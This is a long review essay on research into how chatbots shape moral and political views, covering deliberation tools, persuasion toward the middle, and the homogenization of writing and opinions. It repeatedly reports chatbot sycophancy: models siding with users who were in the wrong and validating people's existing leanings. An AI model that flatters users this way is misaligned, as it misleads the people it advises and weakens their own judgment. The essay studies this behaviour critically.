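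### When is it reasonable to defer?

Deferring to someone else's judgment isn't inherently a problem, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of children who follow their parents' guidance, and they also call it appropriate to treat doctors as authorities.

The same can be true of moral questions. A woman quarrelling with her sister has a stake in the answer, remembers her own reasons better than her sister's, and may be too angry to be fair. An outsider may see the matter more clearly. A chatbot may also provide relevant facts, such as how much work it takes to care for a parent with dementia, as the sister has been doing. If the woman knows all this and asks for a verdict, she is using her judgment about whom to trust.

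Whether her trust is reasonable depends on how much the verdict tells her. Suppose there is an even chance that she was in the right, and treat the Reddit verdicts as correct. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with 51% of writers who were in the wrong. Assume that they would side with 90% of writers who were in the right. Then:

P(in the right | chatbot approves) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) ≈ 0.64

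P(in the right | chatbot disapproves) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.49) ≈ 0.17

A user should gain only a little confidence from a chatbot's approval and lose much more from its disapproval. Participants in the experiments tended to do the reverse, since they put more trust in the chatbot that approved.

Even a moral adviser who doesn't flatter has limits. Patients can ask how often a surgeon's operations succeed, but nobody keeps a comparable record for moral verdicts, because people disagree about which ones were right. The chatbot has also heard only one side. And a person can accept a correct verdict without understanding why it is correct. If the woman apologizes because a chatbot told her to, she may be unable to tell her sister what she is sorry for. If she always asks a chatbot, she may get worse at working out what she did wrong.

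A user who has asked a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister can at least check for flattery by describing the quarrel again in a new conversation, as her sister would. If the chatbot sides with the sister as readily as it sided with her, its first verdict gave her no reason to defer to it.

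## Does AI-assisted deliberation narrow disagreement or widen it?

In deliberation, people consider the reasons of those who disagree with them before they decide. Researchers have brought AI into this process in three main ways, with different results. When an AI drafted statements for small groups to agree on, the groups became somewhat less divided. When people each discussed a policy alone with a chatbot, their views moved slightly further apart, though this may be due to chance. When researchers told chatbots to argue for the middle position, or against people's most extreme opinions, views became less extreme. These experiments all measured political attitudes rather than moral views, although some of the questions, such as how many people a country should imprison, are partly moral.

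### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to find statements that people with opposing opinions can all accept. The name refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal citizens could settle public questions by giving each other reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talked to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

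1. Each member privately writes an opinion, typically about 65 words long.
2. An LLM drafts many candidate statements for the group, based on all the opinions.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the most successful statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
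6. The system drafts and selects new statements in the same way, now using the criticisms too, and the members rank those.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule in step 4 strongly affects what kind of statement wins. Suppose the candidates are (A) lower the voting age to 16, (B) lower it for local elections only and (C) keep it at 18. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each, and B would come last. The Schulze method, a rule suited to this system, compares the statements two at a time. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one member ranks it first.

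A rule like this can select a compromise that few people would have proposed. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when an LLM has written all the candidates.

### Less division within groups

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts, because the human mediators could not revise theirs after criticism. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

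People can like a statement without changing their minds, so the researchers also asked members for their own positions before and after the discussion. They calculated "group agreement" as the difference between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. A three-to-two split scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the main experiments, this score rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one member of a group split three to two joining the majority in one discussion out of five. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

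Some of this narrowing might have happened anyway once people knew what the others thought, so the researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions, with no group statements. Agreement in these groups didn't change, so reading other people's opinions isn't enough to explain the effect. But members of these groups couldn't answer each other either, so the comparison doesn't show whether the AI reduces division more than an ordinary discussion would. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when groups had preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's. The narrowing may therefore come from having a mediator, human or not, propose a shared position.

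In 60% of discussions, members reported that their view hadn't changed, and in 30% they reported moving closer to the group. Yet in two-thirds of discussions, they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Members can evidently endorse a shared text without feeling that their view has changed.

Groups can also become less divided internally without the country becoming less divided. Suppose one group has four supporters of a policy and one opponent, while another has one supporter and four opponents. If the lone dissenter in each group joins the majority, both groups become unanimous and group agreement rises from 60 to 100 in each, but the ten people are still split five to five.

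### The influence of minorities

Tessler and colleagues tested whether a system that looks for broad approval simply writes down what the majority thinks. They used software that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they found the direction in these numbers that runs from "agree" to "disagree", then measured where the opinions and the group statements fell along it. People with the minority view made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones, apparently because their criticisms pulled the text toward their side.

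This is good evidence that the system didn't ignore minorities, but it concerns only how far a statement leans to one side. A statement could move toward the minority's position and still leave out the reason that mattered most to them. For example, a parent who opposes votes at 16 because she fears that teachers will influence pupils might get a statement that limits the vote to local elections but doesn't mention schools. Outside raters saw no significant difference in how well the AI's and the human mediators' statements included the minority view.

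Minorities also influenced people's views less than they influenced the text. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Some members may have moved toward the majority because they found its case better, and others because they saw that they were outnumbered. People didn't move further toward the majority when more of the statements they had read leaned that way, which counts somewhat against repetition having persuaded them. That result doesn't rule out conformity, since a single statement can be enough to show someone that they are in the minority.

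### A virtual citizens' assembly

The researchers also recruited 200 people who were representative of the UK population and had all the groups discuss the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. This allowed them to see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions, they did:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
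| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change.

Conformity within groups could produce part of such a pattern. If 60% of people support a proposal, nobody is neutral, and every random group of five adopts its majority's view, about 68% will support it afterward. Support for reducing the prison population rose further than that, even though members usually reported no change of view. On asylum, only 39% agreed at the start, so conformity would probably have reduced support unless many people were neutral. Something besides conformity probably contributed, such as arguments that came up in many groups.

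Another possibility is that the model was slanted. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further toward agreeing with a proposal when more of their statements leaned that way. The relationship was in that direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and they conclude that the evidence is against a slant. This test would miss a slant that affected all the groups equally, because it only compares groups with each other. The assembly also had no groups that deliberated without the AI, so it can't show whether people would have moved the same way with human mediators.

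### Is agreement the point of deliberation?

Several political theorists object that the Habermas Machine misrepresents Habermas. According to Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Habermas thinks that people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose their positions. But he doesn't think deliberation has to produce agreement, and he even calls consensus "unattainable". People can deliberate well and still disagree, and any decision they reach must remain open to challenge. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

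Palomo Hernández objects to the design of DeepMind's Habermas Machine as well as to its name. Participants only write opinions and rank statements, always in private, so nobody has to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. They also had no say in what they discussed, because an LLM generated the questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to the use of AI in citizens' assemblies. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, takes the milder view that AI should support the human relationships on which deliberation depends.

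A later paper by members of the DeepMind team, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it. A statement could therefore read "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and set the agenda for the next discussion. The statements are proposals that people can criticize or reject, not binding decisions. The paper answers part of the objection, although it wasn't written as a reply to these critics. An earlier version came out in August 2025, before Volpe's and Palomo Hernández's articles.

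Under this definition, the machine can report disagreement, but because it selects statements by predicted approval, it does so only if members are likely to prefer a statement that includes it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a stricter rule, under which every statement must name the remaining conflicts of values and participants can challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Nobody has yet shown that groups would find such statements more useful.

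Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of direct discussion involves a trade-off. People who write in private may be more candid because they don't have to worry about what the others will think, but they have less opportunity to build trust. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the deliberation. Neighbors who have to share a building after the vote, for example, may need trust more than a well-worded statement.

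It was also still unclear in 2026 how such a system would work when a real decision depended on it. Participants in the experiments had little reason to misstate their opinions. If a town council had promised to adopt the final statement, someone who wanted a small tax cut might demand a huge one to move the compromise closer to what they wanted. In larger groups, a statement that a thousand people can endorse may also have little content. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing the thousand into a hundred groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the results in two further stages. People could at least check their own group's statement, but each stage is also another point at which a minority's reasons could be dropped.

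*Habermolt* (2026) describes a more radical change, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The argument for it is that even with a fast mediator, participants must keep reading, writing and coming back, so they can take part only as much as their attention allows. Representatives would save them that work, but people might then never hear the reasons that would have changed their minds.

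### Deliberative polls as a benchmark

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue with each other in structured small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then the organizers repeat the survey. Average opinions often change substantially, participants learn facts about the issues, and on complex policy questions the two political sides may end up closer together.

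Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, used four of these polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, to judge how chatbots influence people. They had 4,088 Americans rate proposals drawn from those polls, 65 in all, on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. About half the proposals concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and the rest concerned how chatbots should behave. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned policy topic with the chatbot, for about ten minutes on average. The control group talked with it about travel.

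For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after a conversation with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the conversations too. This held for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant relationship, and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. That is plausible, but the control group was only a third as large as the treatment group, so a relationship of the same size would have been harder to detect in it. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be more convincing.

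The averages moved in similar directions, but the spread of views did not:

| Change from before to after | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation, political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation, chatbot proposals | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

A chatbot that pushes everyone in the same direction can even widen the spread, for reasons that the next section explains.

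The widening was small. If the standard deviation started at 3 points, for example, a rise of 0.1 would be about 3%. The widening was statistically significant when the researchers compared people's answers before and after the conversations, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). People may answer the same questions somewhat differently the second time whatever they talk about in between, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that the conversations drove people apart. It provides better evidence that the conversations didn't bring people together the way the polls had, since the standard deviation rose and the partisan gap hardly changed.

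### Was sycophancy the cause?

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference. In a deliberative poll, a supporter of higher taxes has to listen to people who oppose the increase. A chatbot can agree with the supporter in one conversation and with an opponent in the next, and leave both more convinced. They say they haven't tested this explanation.

Sycophancy doesn't explain some of their other results well. If chatbots mainly told people what they wanted to hear, Democrats and Republicans should have moved apart on the issues that divide them, but the gap between the parties grew by only 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. Sycophancy should also have pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, but among people who started with similar attitudes, the changes resembled those in the polls. These findings don't rule out sycophancy, because it could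 have widened differences within each party while the chatbots' arguments moved everyone in the same direction.

A simpler explanation is that people had different conversations. Everyone in a deliberative poll receives the same briefing and hears the same experts, but one person discussing nuclear power with a chatbot may ask about waste and another about electricity bills. Their opinions may then diverge because they learned different things. Reading the transcripts would help to tell these explanations apart. If sycophancy is responsible, people should have moved furthest toward the extremes when the chatbot endorsed what they had already said, whereas if different information is responsible, their movement should depend on which considerations came up. An experiment could also give every chatbot the same balanced briefing and check whether the widening disappears.

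The six models had very similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated some as much more enjoyable and compelling than others. So the result probably doesn't come from a flaw unique to one company's model, although it could come from something the models share.

### How good a standard are the polls?

Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberative polling as a fair way to change people's minds, and they count it in a chatbot's favor if its influence looks similar. This standard is procedural, in that it doesn't assume one side of each policy debate is right. A later section discusses procedural standards in general, but deliberative polls also have particular weaknesses as a test of chatbots.

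The choice of briefing materials and experts can influence a poll's result. If the organizers of an energy poll and the developers of a chatbot rely on the same mainstream sources, the poll and the chatbot will move opinions the same way, whether or not the sources are right. Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and the poll about chatbots dates from 2023, when most people had little experience with them.

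Even when a poll and a chatbot conversation move people's views in the same direction, the reasons may differ. People in a poll might support nuclear power after questioning an engineer, while people in a conversation might support it because a chatbot sounded confident. Views may also move in opposite directions for a good reason, for example if the chatbot tells people about a study that came out after the poll. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating large differences case by case.

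The difference in spread is even harder to judge. People in the polls may have moved closer because they had better information, or because it is uncomfortable to keep disagreeing with a group of pleasant strangers. If discomfort was the reason, the chatbots' failure to narrow disagreement would not be a defect.

### Chatbots that argue for the middle

The experiments above did not give the AI a target opinion, but in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) instructed GPT-4o to move people to the midpoint of a scale. In the first experiment, 811 Americans rated US support for Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), where 4 meant keeping support at its current level. Walter excluded anyone who chose 4 at the start. The chatbot received arguments to use against each side and had six minutes to persuade each participant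 to choose 4.

Talking with the chatbot reduced people's average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points compared with a control group, though most people didn't change their answer. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15% in the chatbot group, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and didn't change in the control group. A month later, 70% of the participants answered a follow-up survey disguised as an unrelated study, and the effect was still significant.

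Walter calls the control chatbot "neutral", but its instructions were to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. This may have made some people more resistant to changing their answers, which would make the persuasive chatbot look more effective than it was. People who talked with the persuasive chatbot were slightly less certain of their views than the control group, but we can't tell which chatbot caused the difference. A control group that discussed something else would have helped to separate their effects.

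The second experiment, with 838 people, was about reducing immigration. It compared the chatbot with a text that listed the same arguments and with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar by moving their partner's opinion. People enjoyed talking with the chatbot more, but it wasn't significantly better at moving them toward the middle than the text or the human persuaders. Average distance from the midpoint fell in all three groups, though by Walter's own test the fall in the human group could be due to chance.

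Every group in this experiment was exposed to persuasion, so the reductions are hard to interpret. Walter again excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so some of the movement toward it may be regression to the mean, as in the Hong Kong study. That effect is probably small within a single session, but the reduction was also only about half as large as in the first experiment.

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel asked 1,035 Americans about Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, then had GPT-4o-mini argue against each person's most extreme opinion. Some participants got a blunt chatbot, while others got one that acknowledged their views, hedged its claims and, in most cases, asked questions. A control group talked about firefighters. Across two experiments, the blunt chatbot and the one that asked questions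 each left people with less extreme opinions than the control group, with effect sizes of 0.28 and 0.27. The first experiment on its own showed no significant differences between groups. The researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation.

This effect is described as depolarization, but it may be ordinary persuasion. Participants started on average more than four points from the midpoint, out of a possible five, so any argument that moved them would almost certainly move them toward the middle. If the same chatbot had argued just as well against someone with a mild opinion, it might have pushed them past the midpoint to the opposite side.

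The chatbot that listened and asked questions changed opinions about as much as the blunt one did, but its manner made a clear difference to how people felt about those who disagreed with them. After talking with it, people felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them than the control group did, with effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.31 on two measures. They were also more willing to talk with someone who disagreed with them than people who had used the blunt chatbot were.

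### Depolarization or homogenization?

People can see the same fall in the spread of views as good or bad, depending on what they call it. If six people who disagree about gun laws each move halfway to the middle, the standard deviation of their views falls by half, and a political scientist may welcome this as depolarization. A philosopher who sees the same drop in their views on whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative may worry that a chatbot is homogenizing their moral views.

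Researchers also use these words for different quantities. Walter measured how far answers were from the midpoint of the scale, as did Hruschka and Appel. That distance can grow even as people's answers move closer together. Suppose the six people who answered 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9 on the scale from 0 to 10 all change their answer to 8. Their standard deviation falls from 2.6 to zero, so they have homogenized completely. But their average distance from the midpoint rises from 2 points to 3, so by that measure they have become more polarized.

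Walter defends the midpoint as a natural, neutral reference point, but its position depends on how the question is worded. In the Ukraine experiment, the midpoint was US policy in December 2024. If the government had doubled its support the month before, a chatbot with the same instructions would have argued for a different policy. A question about whether to send American troops would also have had a different midpoint. So a chatbot that argues for the middle takes a side chosen by whoever wrote the scale.

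The middle position can also be wrong. Hruschka and Appel say that reducing polarization is not a reasonable goal when one side holds racist or sexist views, and that it can work against a minority demanding equal rights. In 1850, a chatbot instructed to bring Americans together on slavery would have argued with abolitionists as well as slaveholders. It might have left the country calmer and in closer agreement, but with worse moral views by a standard that counts enslaved people's interests equally.

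People can want less political hostility without wanting everyone to agree. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages while two people discussed a divisive issue online. Only one person received the suggestions and could use, edit or ignore them. The other person rated the conversation higher than people did when neither had an assistant. Both became more willing to let their opponents express and argue for their views, but their own policy positions stayed the same.

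## Are people's moral views becoming more alike?

Nobody has shown that chatbots are making people's moral views more alike. There is good evidence that models give similar answers, and that people's texts become more uniform when an AI rewrites them. There is weaker evidence that users end up with the same considerations in mind. There is very little evidence about how much users' moral views differ from one another.

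These are easy to confuse. Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot whether to move an aging father into a care home against his wishes. They may all get much the same answer, and those who have the chatbot write to their siblings may send similar emails. Many may also start thinking about the risk of a fall, which few had considered. But they could still disagree about the care home as much as before, because some care more about the father's safety and others about his right to decide.

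### How varied are the models' answers?

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, tested 27 models on 155 topics, from marriage and genocide to K-pop. They asked about each topic in 200 different ways, used another model to split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then measured variety with a formula that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

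D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of a model's claims that have meaning i. A model scores 4 if it makes four different claims equally often, but about 1.8 if it makes one of them 85% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each.

GPT-5 had the highest average diversity score of any model, 2,621, but the top web pages from a Google search, up to 40 per topic, scored 3,110. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than search, when the correct figure is about 16%.) The gap has been closing, since diversity rose over about three years in every model family except Qwen. Giving the models web pages raised their average score by about 70%. Larger models tended to give less varied answers than smaller ones.

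The comparison with search concerns what many users would find collectively. Few people read 40 web pages about marriage, and someone who reads only the top result may see fewer claims than someone who asks a chatbot. Wright and colleagues also counted claims about the world, not moral judgments.

Tests with moral questions also found a narrow range of answers. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes research in which GPT-3.5 answered the World Values Survey and a moral questionnaire 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and they were closest to answers from Western societies. This is partly to be expected, since one person answering 1,000 times would also vary less than a population. But the narrow range matters more in a model, because a model advises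 millions of people and no single person does.

Asking in another language doesn't solve the problem. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral evaluations in several languages with survey data from the corresponding populations. The model's answers varied by language, but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries. Models can also be wrong about what people in a country believe. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and checked the estimates against survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and stereotyped for others, especially those in the Middle East. A woman in Cairo who asks a chatbot what most Egyptians think about divorce might therefore get a stereotyped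 answer.

### Does AI make writing more uniform?

The most extensive evidence about writing comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts. Most are Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onward, which the researchers used to track how much the complexity of people's writing varied each month.

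After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variation in complexity declined on Reddit, in the news articles and among the abstracts. The timing alone doesn't show that AI was responsible, and among the abstracts the decline had started earlier. On Reddit and among the abstracts, the amount of AI-written text helped predict how much complexity varied some months later. The researchers found no significant relationship of this kind for the news articles.

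An experiment provides better evidence about the cause. The researchers took 2,000 Reddit stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish them. They report that this reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50%, so the standard deviation, its square root, fell by about 11 to 29%. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%, although this may have been chance.

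The rewrites mostly kept the original content. Software scored how close each rewrite was in meaning to its original, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. But people often ask a chatbot for more than polishing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which extensive use of an LLM led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. In those essays the content changed as well as the style, though someone who hands in a neutral essay may still have a firm opinion.

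Uniform writing can also hide differences in moral views. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues trained software to predict writers' moral values, as measured by questionnaires, from their texts. On an accuracy score where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.521, the software scored 0.640 on the original texts and 0.578 on the AI rewrites. Rewriting removed about half of the software's advantage over guessing. It also made the software more likely to misclassify Republicans as Democrats.

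None of these writers had changed their minds, because the models had rewritten their old texts without involving them. A researcher who tracks moral views through online posts could therefore wrongly conclude that those views are converging. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to ask people directly and make sure they answer without an AI's help.

### Do users end up with the same considerations in mind?

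Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani make the broadest case that people's moral views are becoming more alike. They worry about the loss of "cognitive diversity", meaning variety in people's language, perspectives and reasoning. In their view, a model's training favors common patterns over rare ones, and training on human preferences narrows its answers further. Hundreds of millions of people then consult the same few models and pick up some of their wording, framing and ways of reasoning. What people write may later become training data, which would reinforce the narrowing.

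Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani think chatbots differ from schools, books and search engines, which can also make people more alike, because a chatbot can supply the finished reasoning. To use an idea from a book, a reader has to absorb it and connect it with what they already know, and people do this in different ways. The three researchers accept that diversity has drawbacks, for example when people need to coordinate, and that some standardization can be useful. They also acknowledge that nobody has followed people for long enough to learn how sustained chatbot use affects their reasoning.

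Some experiments support the idea that AI models make their users' ideas and writing more alike. People who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, but their ideas were more similar to other participants'. A 2025 preprint of the same article describes an experiment in which Indian participants wrote with AI help about subjects such as food. Their essays became more like those of American participants and mentioned fewer local rituals and symbols.

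These tasks were creative or descriptive, and the researchers measured what people produced with the AI's help. The results don't show which considerations participants would think of on their own a week later, when a friend asked them for advice.

Advice on real dilemmas is closer to moral questions, and Rahman and colleagues found that people's advice was no more uniform after a chatbot conversation than in the control group. But control participants who faced the same dilemma had all read the same AI-written text about it, which may have made their advice more alike too. A third group that read nothing would show whether the conversation or the text narrows the considerations people raise.

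### Direct evidence on people's choices and views

The closest thing to a direct measurement of convergence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,510 US adults each completed ten of 30 decision tasks. Eight of the tasks had a moral side, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, they were then randomly assigned to decide without a chatbot or to talk for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one that the researchers had told to help people feel confident in their leaning.

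The table shows how far apart the final choices were, on average, between people who had leaned in opposite directions.

| Before deciding | Gap in final choices (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The more sycophantic one made no significant difference. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected an ordinary chatbot to push people further apart. The ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of the 102 other models to which Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages.

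Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence to users learning something from the chatbot and discounting the flattery they expected. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were more accurate, so some of the convergence was probably toward the truth. The gap also narrowed in the moral tasks, and the effect didn't differ significantly from that in other tasks, but moral tasks have no agreed answer to check against.

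But the experiment measured choices, most of them not moral, and people's choices can change without their moral views changing. For example, the experimenters doubled whatever participants sent to the stranger, and someone who sent more after the chatbot pointed this out may care about strangers as much as before. The gap between two group averages can also shrink while people within each group become more varied. And participants decided right after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the convergence lasted.

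Other experiments don't show the same pattern. Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in people's value priorities right after the conversation, and in *DeliberationBench* the spread of policy attitudes rose slightly.

No study seems to have tracked how much moral views vary across a whole population as chatbot use grew, either within one country or across several. Vicario and colleagues, like Zewail and colleagues, used surveys from many countries, but they compared people's answers with models' answers. They didn't test whether moral views in different countries had become more alike. If a future survey found that they had, chatbots would be only one possible cause, along with migration, schooling and social media.

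### A simple model of mirroring

The simple algebraic model below helps explain why the same kind of conversation can narrow the spread of views in one study but not in another. It is an illustration, not an estimate of chatbots' actual effects.

Suppose a user's view is at x on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot has a default position c, but it also mirrors the user to some degree s, so the stance it takes in the conversation is:

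stance = (1 − s)c + s·x

If s is 0, it takes the same position with everyone. If s is 1, it repeats each user's own view. The user then moves a fraction w of the way toward that stance:

new view = x + w(1 − s)(c − x)

If two people start some distance apart, this formula multiplies the distance by 1 − w(1 − s). It does the same to the standard deviation of a whole group. Take the six people who answered 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9 about lying to a dying relative, and let them talk with a chatbot whose default position is 8. If each moves a fifth of the way toward its stance (w = 0.2), the results are:

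| Mirroring (s) | Stance toward the person at 1 | Stance toward the person at 9 | New average | New standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 2.6 |

The spread of views falls by a fifth if the chatbot doesn't mirror users' views and stays the same if it mirrors them completely. The chatbot's default position affects the average view but not how much the spread falls, so a chatbot with good moral views would homogenize people as much as one with bad views. If a chatbot took a more extreme version of each user's view, s would be above 1 and the spread would grow.

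The effect of the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment corresponds to a w(1 − s) of about 0.21, and that of the more sycophantic one to about 0.03. More mirroring would explain the difference, and so would a lower w, if people gave less weight to a chatbot that agreed with everything.

Small effects could add up over many conversations. If every conversation had the same effect and the effects lasted, ten conversations at w = 0.2 and s = 0 would shrink the spread to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original size. At s = 0.9, about 82% would remain. But in Rahman's experiment, most of the shift had disappeared by the next task. If that is typical, the effects won't compound.

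In the model so far, everyone is equally easy to persuade. If people differ in w, pushing them all toward the same position can spread their views out. Suppose two people who are both at 5 talk with a chatbot at 10. If one has a w of 0 and the other has a w of 0.2, they end up at 5 and 6. Something like this might explain why views in *DeliberationBench* spread out slightly while the average moved.

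The result also depends on which people are easier to persuade. Suppose instead that the two people start at 3 and 7. If only the person at 7 moves, they end up further apart, at 3 and 7.6. If only the person at 3 moves, they end up closer together, at 4.4 and 7. A chatbot's moral leaning and average effect therefore aren't enough to predict whether a group will become more alike.

### What could keep views apart?

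Personalization is one reason to doubt that chatbots will make everyone think alike. A chatbot with information about a user's religion, or about what they said last month about their father, may give that user different advice than it would give a stranger. In the model, this raises s. But when chatbots preserve disagreement by mirroring users' views, they leave those views unchanged and may also entrench them.

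Competition between companies might also help keep people's moral views diverse, if the companies' models have different moral outlooks. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies' models differed systematically in which moral considerations they relied on. But most models gave more weight than the average American to considerations that liberals favor, and less to those that conservatives favor. More capable models were further from the American average.

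Rival models would have to disagree a great deal to prevent convergence. Suppose people choose among them at random, with w = 0.2 and no mirroring. A user's new view is then 80% their old view and 20% the model's, so the new variance is:

new variance = 0.64 × variance among people + 0.04 × variance among models

The variance of people's views stays the same only if the variance among models is nine times the variance among people, which means a standard deviation three times as large. If the models disagreed only as much as people do, the standard deviation of people's views would still fall by about 18%, compared with 20% if everyone used the same model. This is because each person moves toward a position unrelated to their own, which shrinks the original differences between people whichever models they use.

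The result changes if people choose a chatbot that shares their outlook. When the person at 3 uses a chatbot at 3 and the person at 7 uses one at 7, neither moves. Separate chatbots for conservatives and liberals would therefore preserve disagreement, much as complete mirroring does. Variety among models may still be valuable for other reasons. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) defends it as a way to keep knowledge from narrowing.

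Chatbots can also introduce people to views they wouldn't otherwise encounter. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those with a balanced chatbot and 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the percentages don't show whether opinions became more or less varied.

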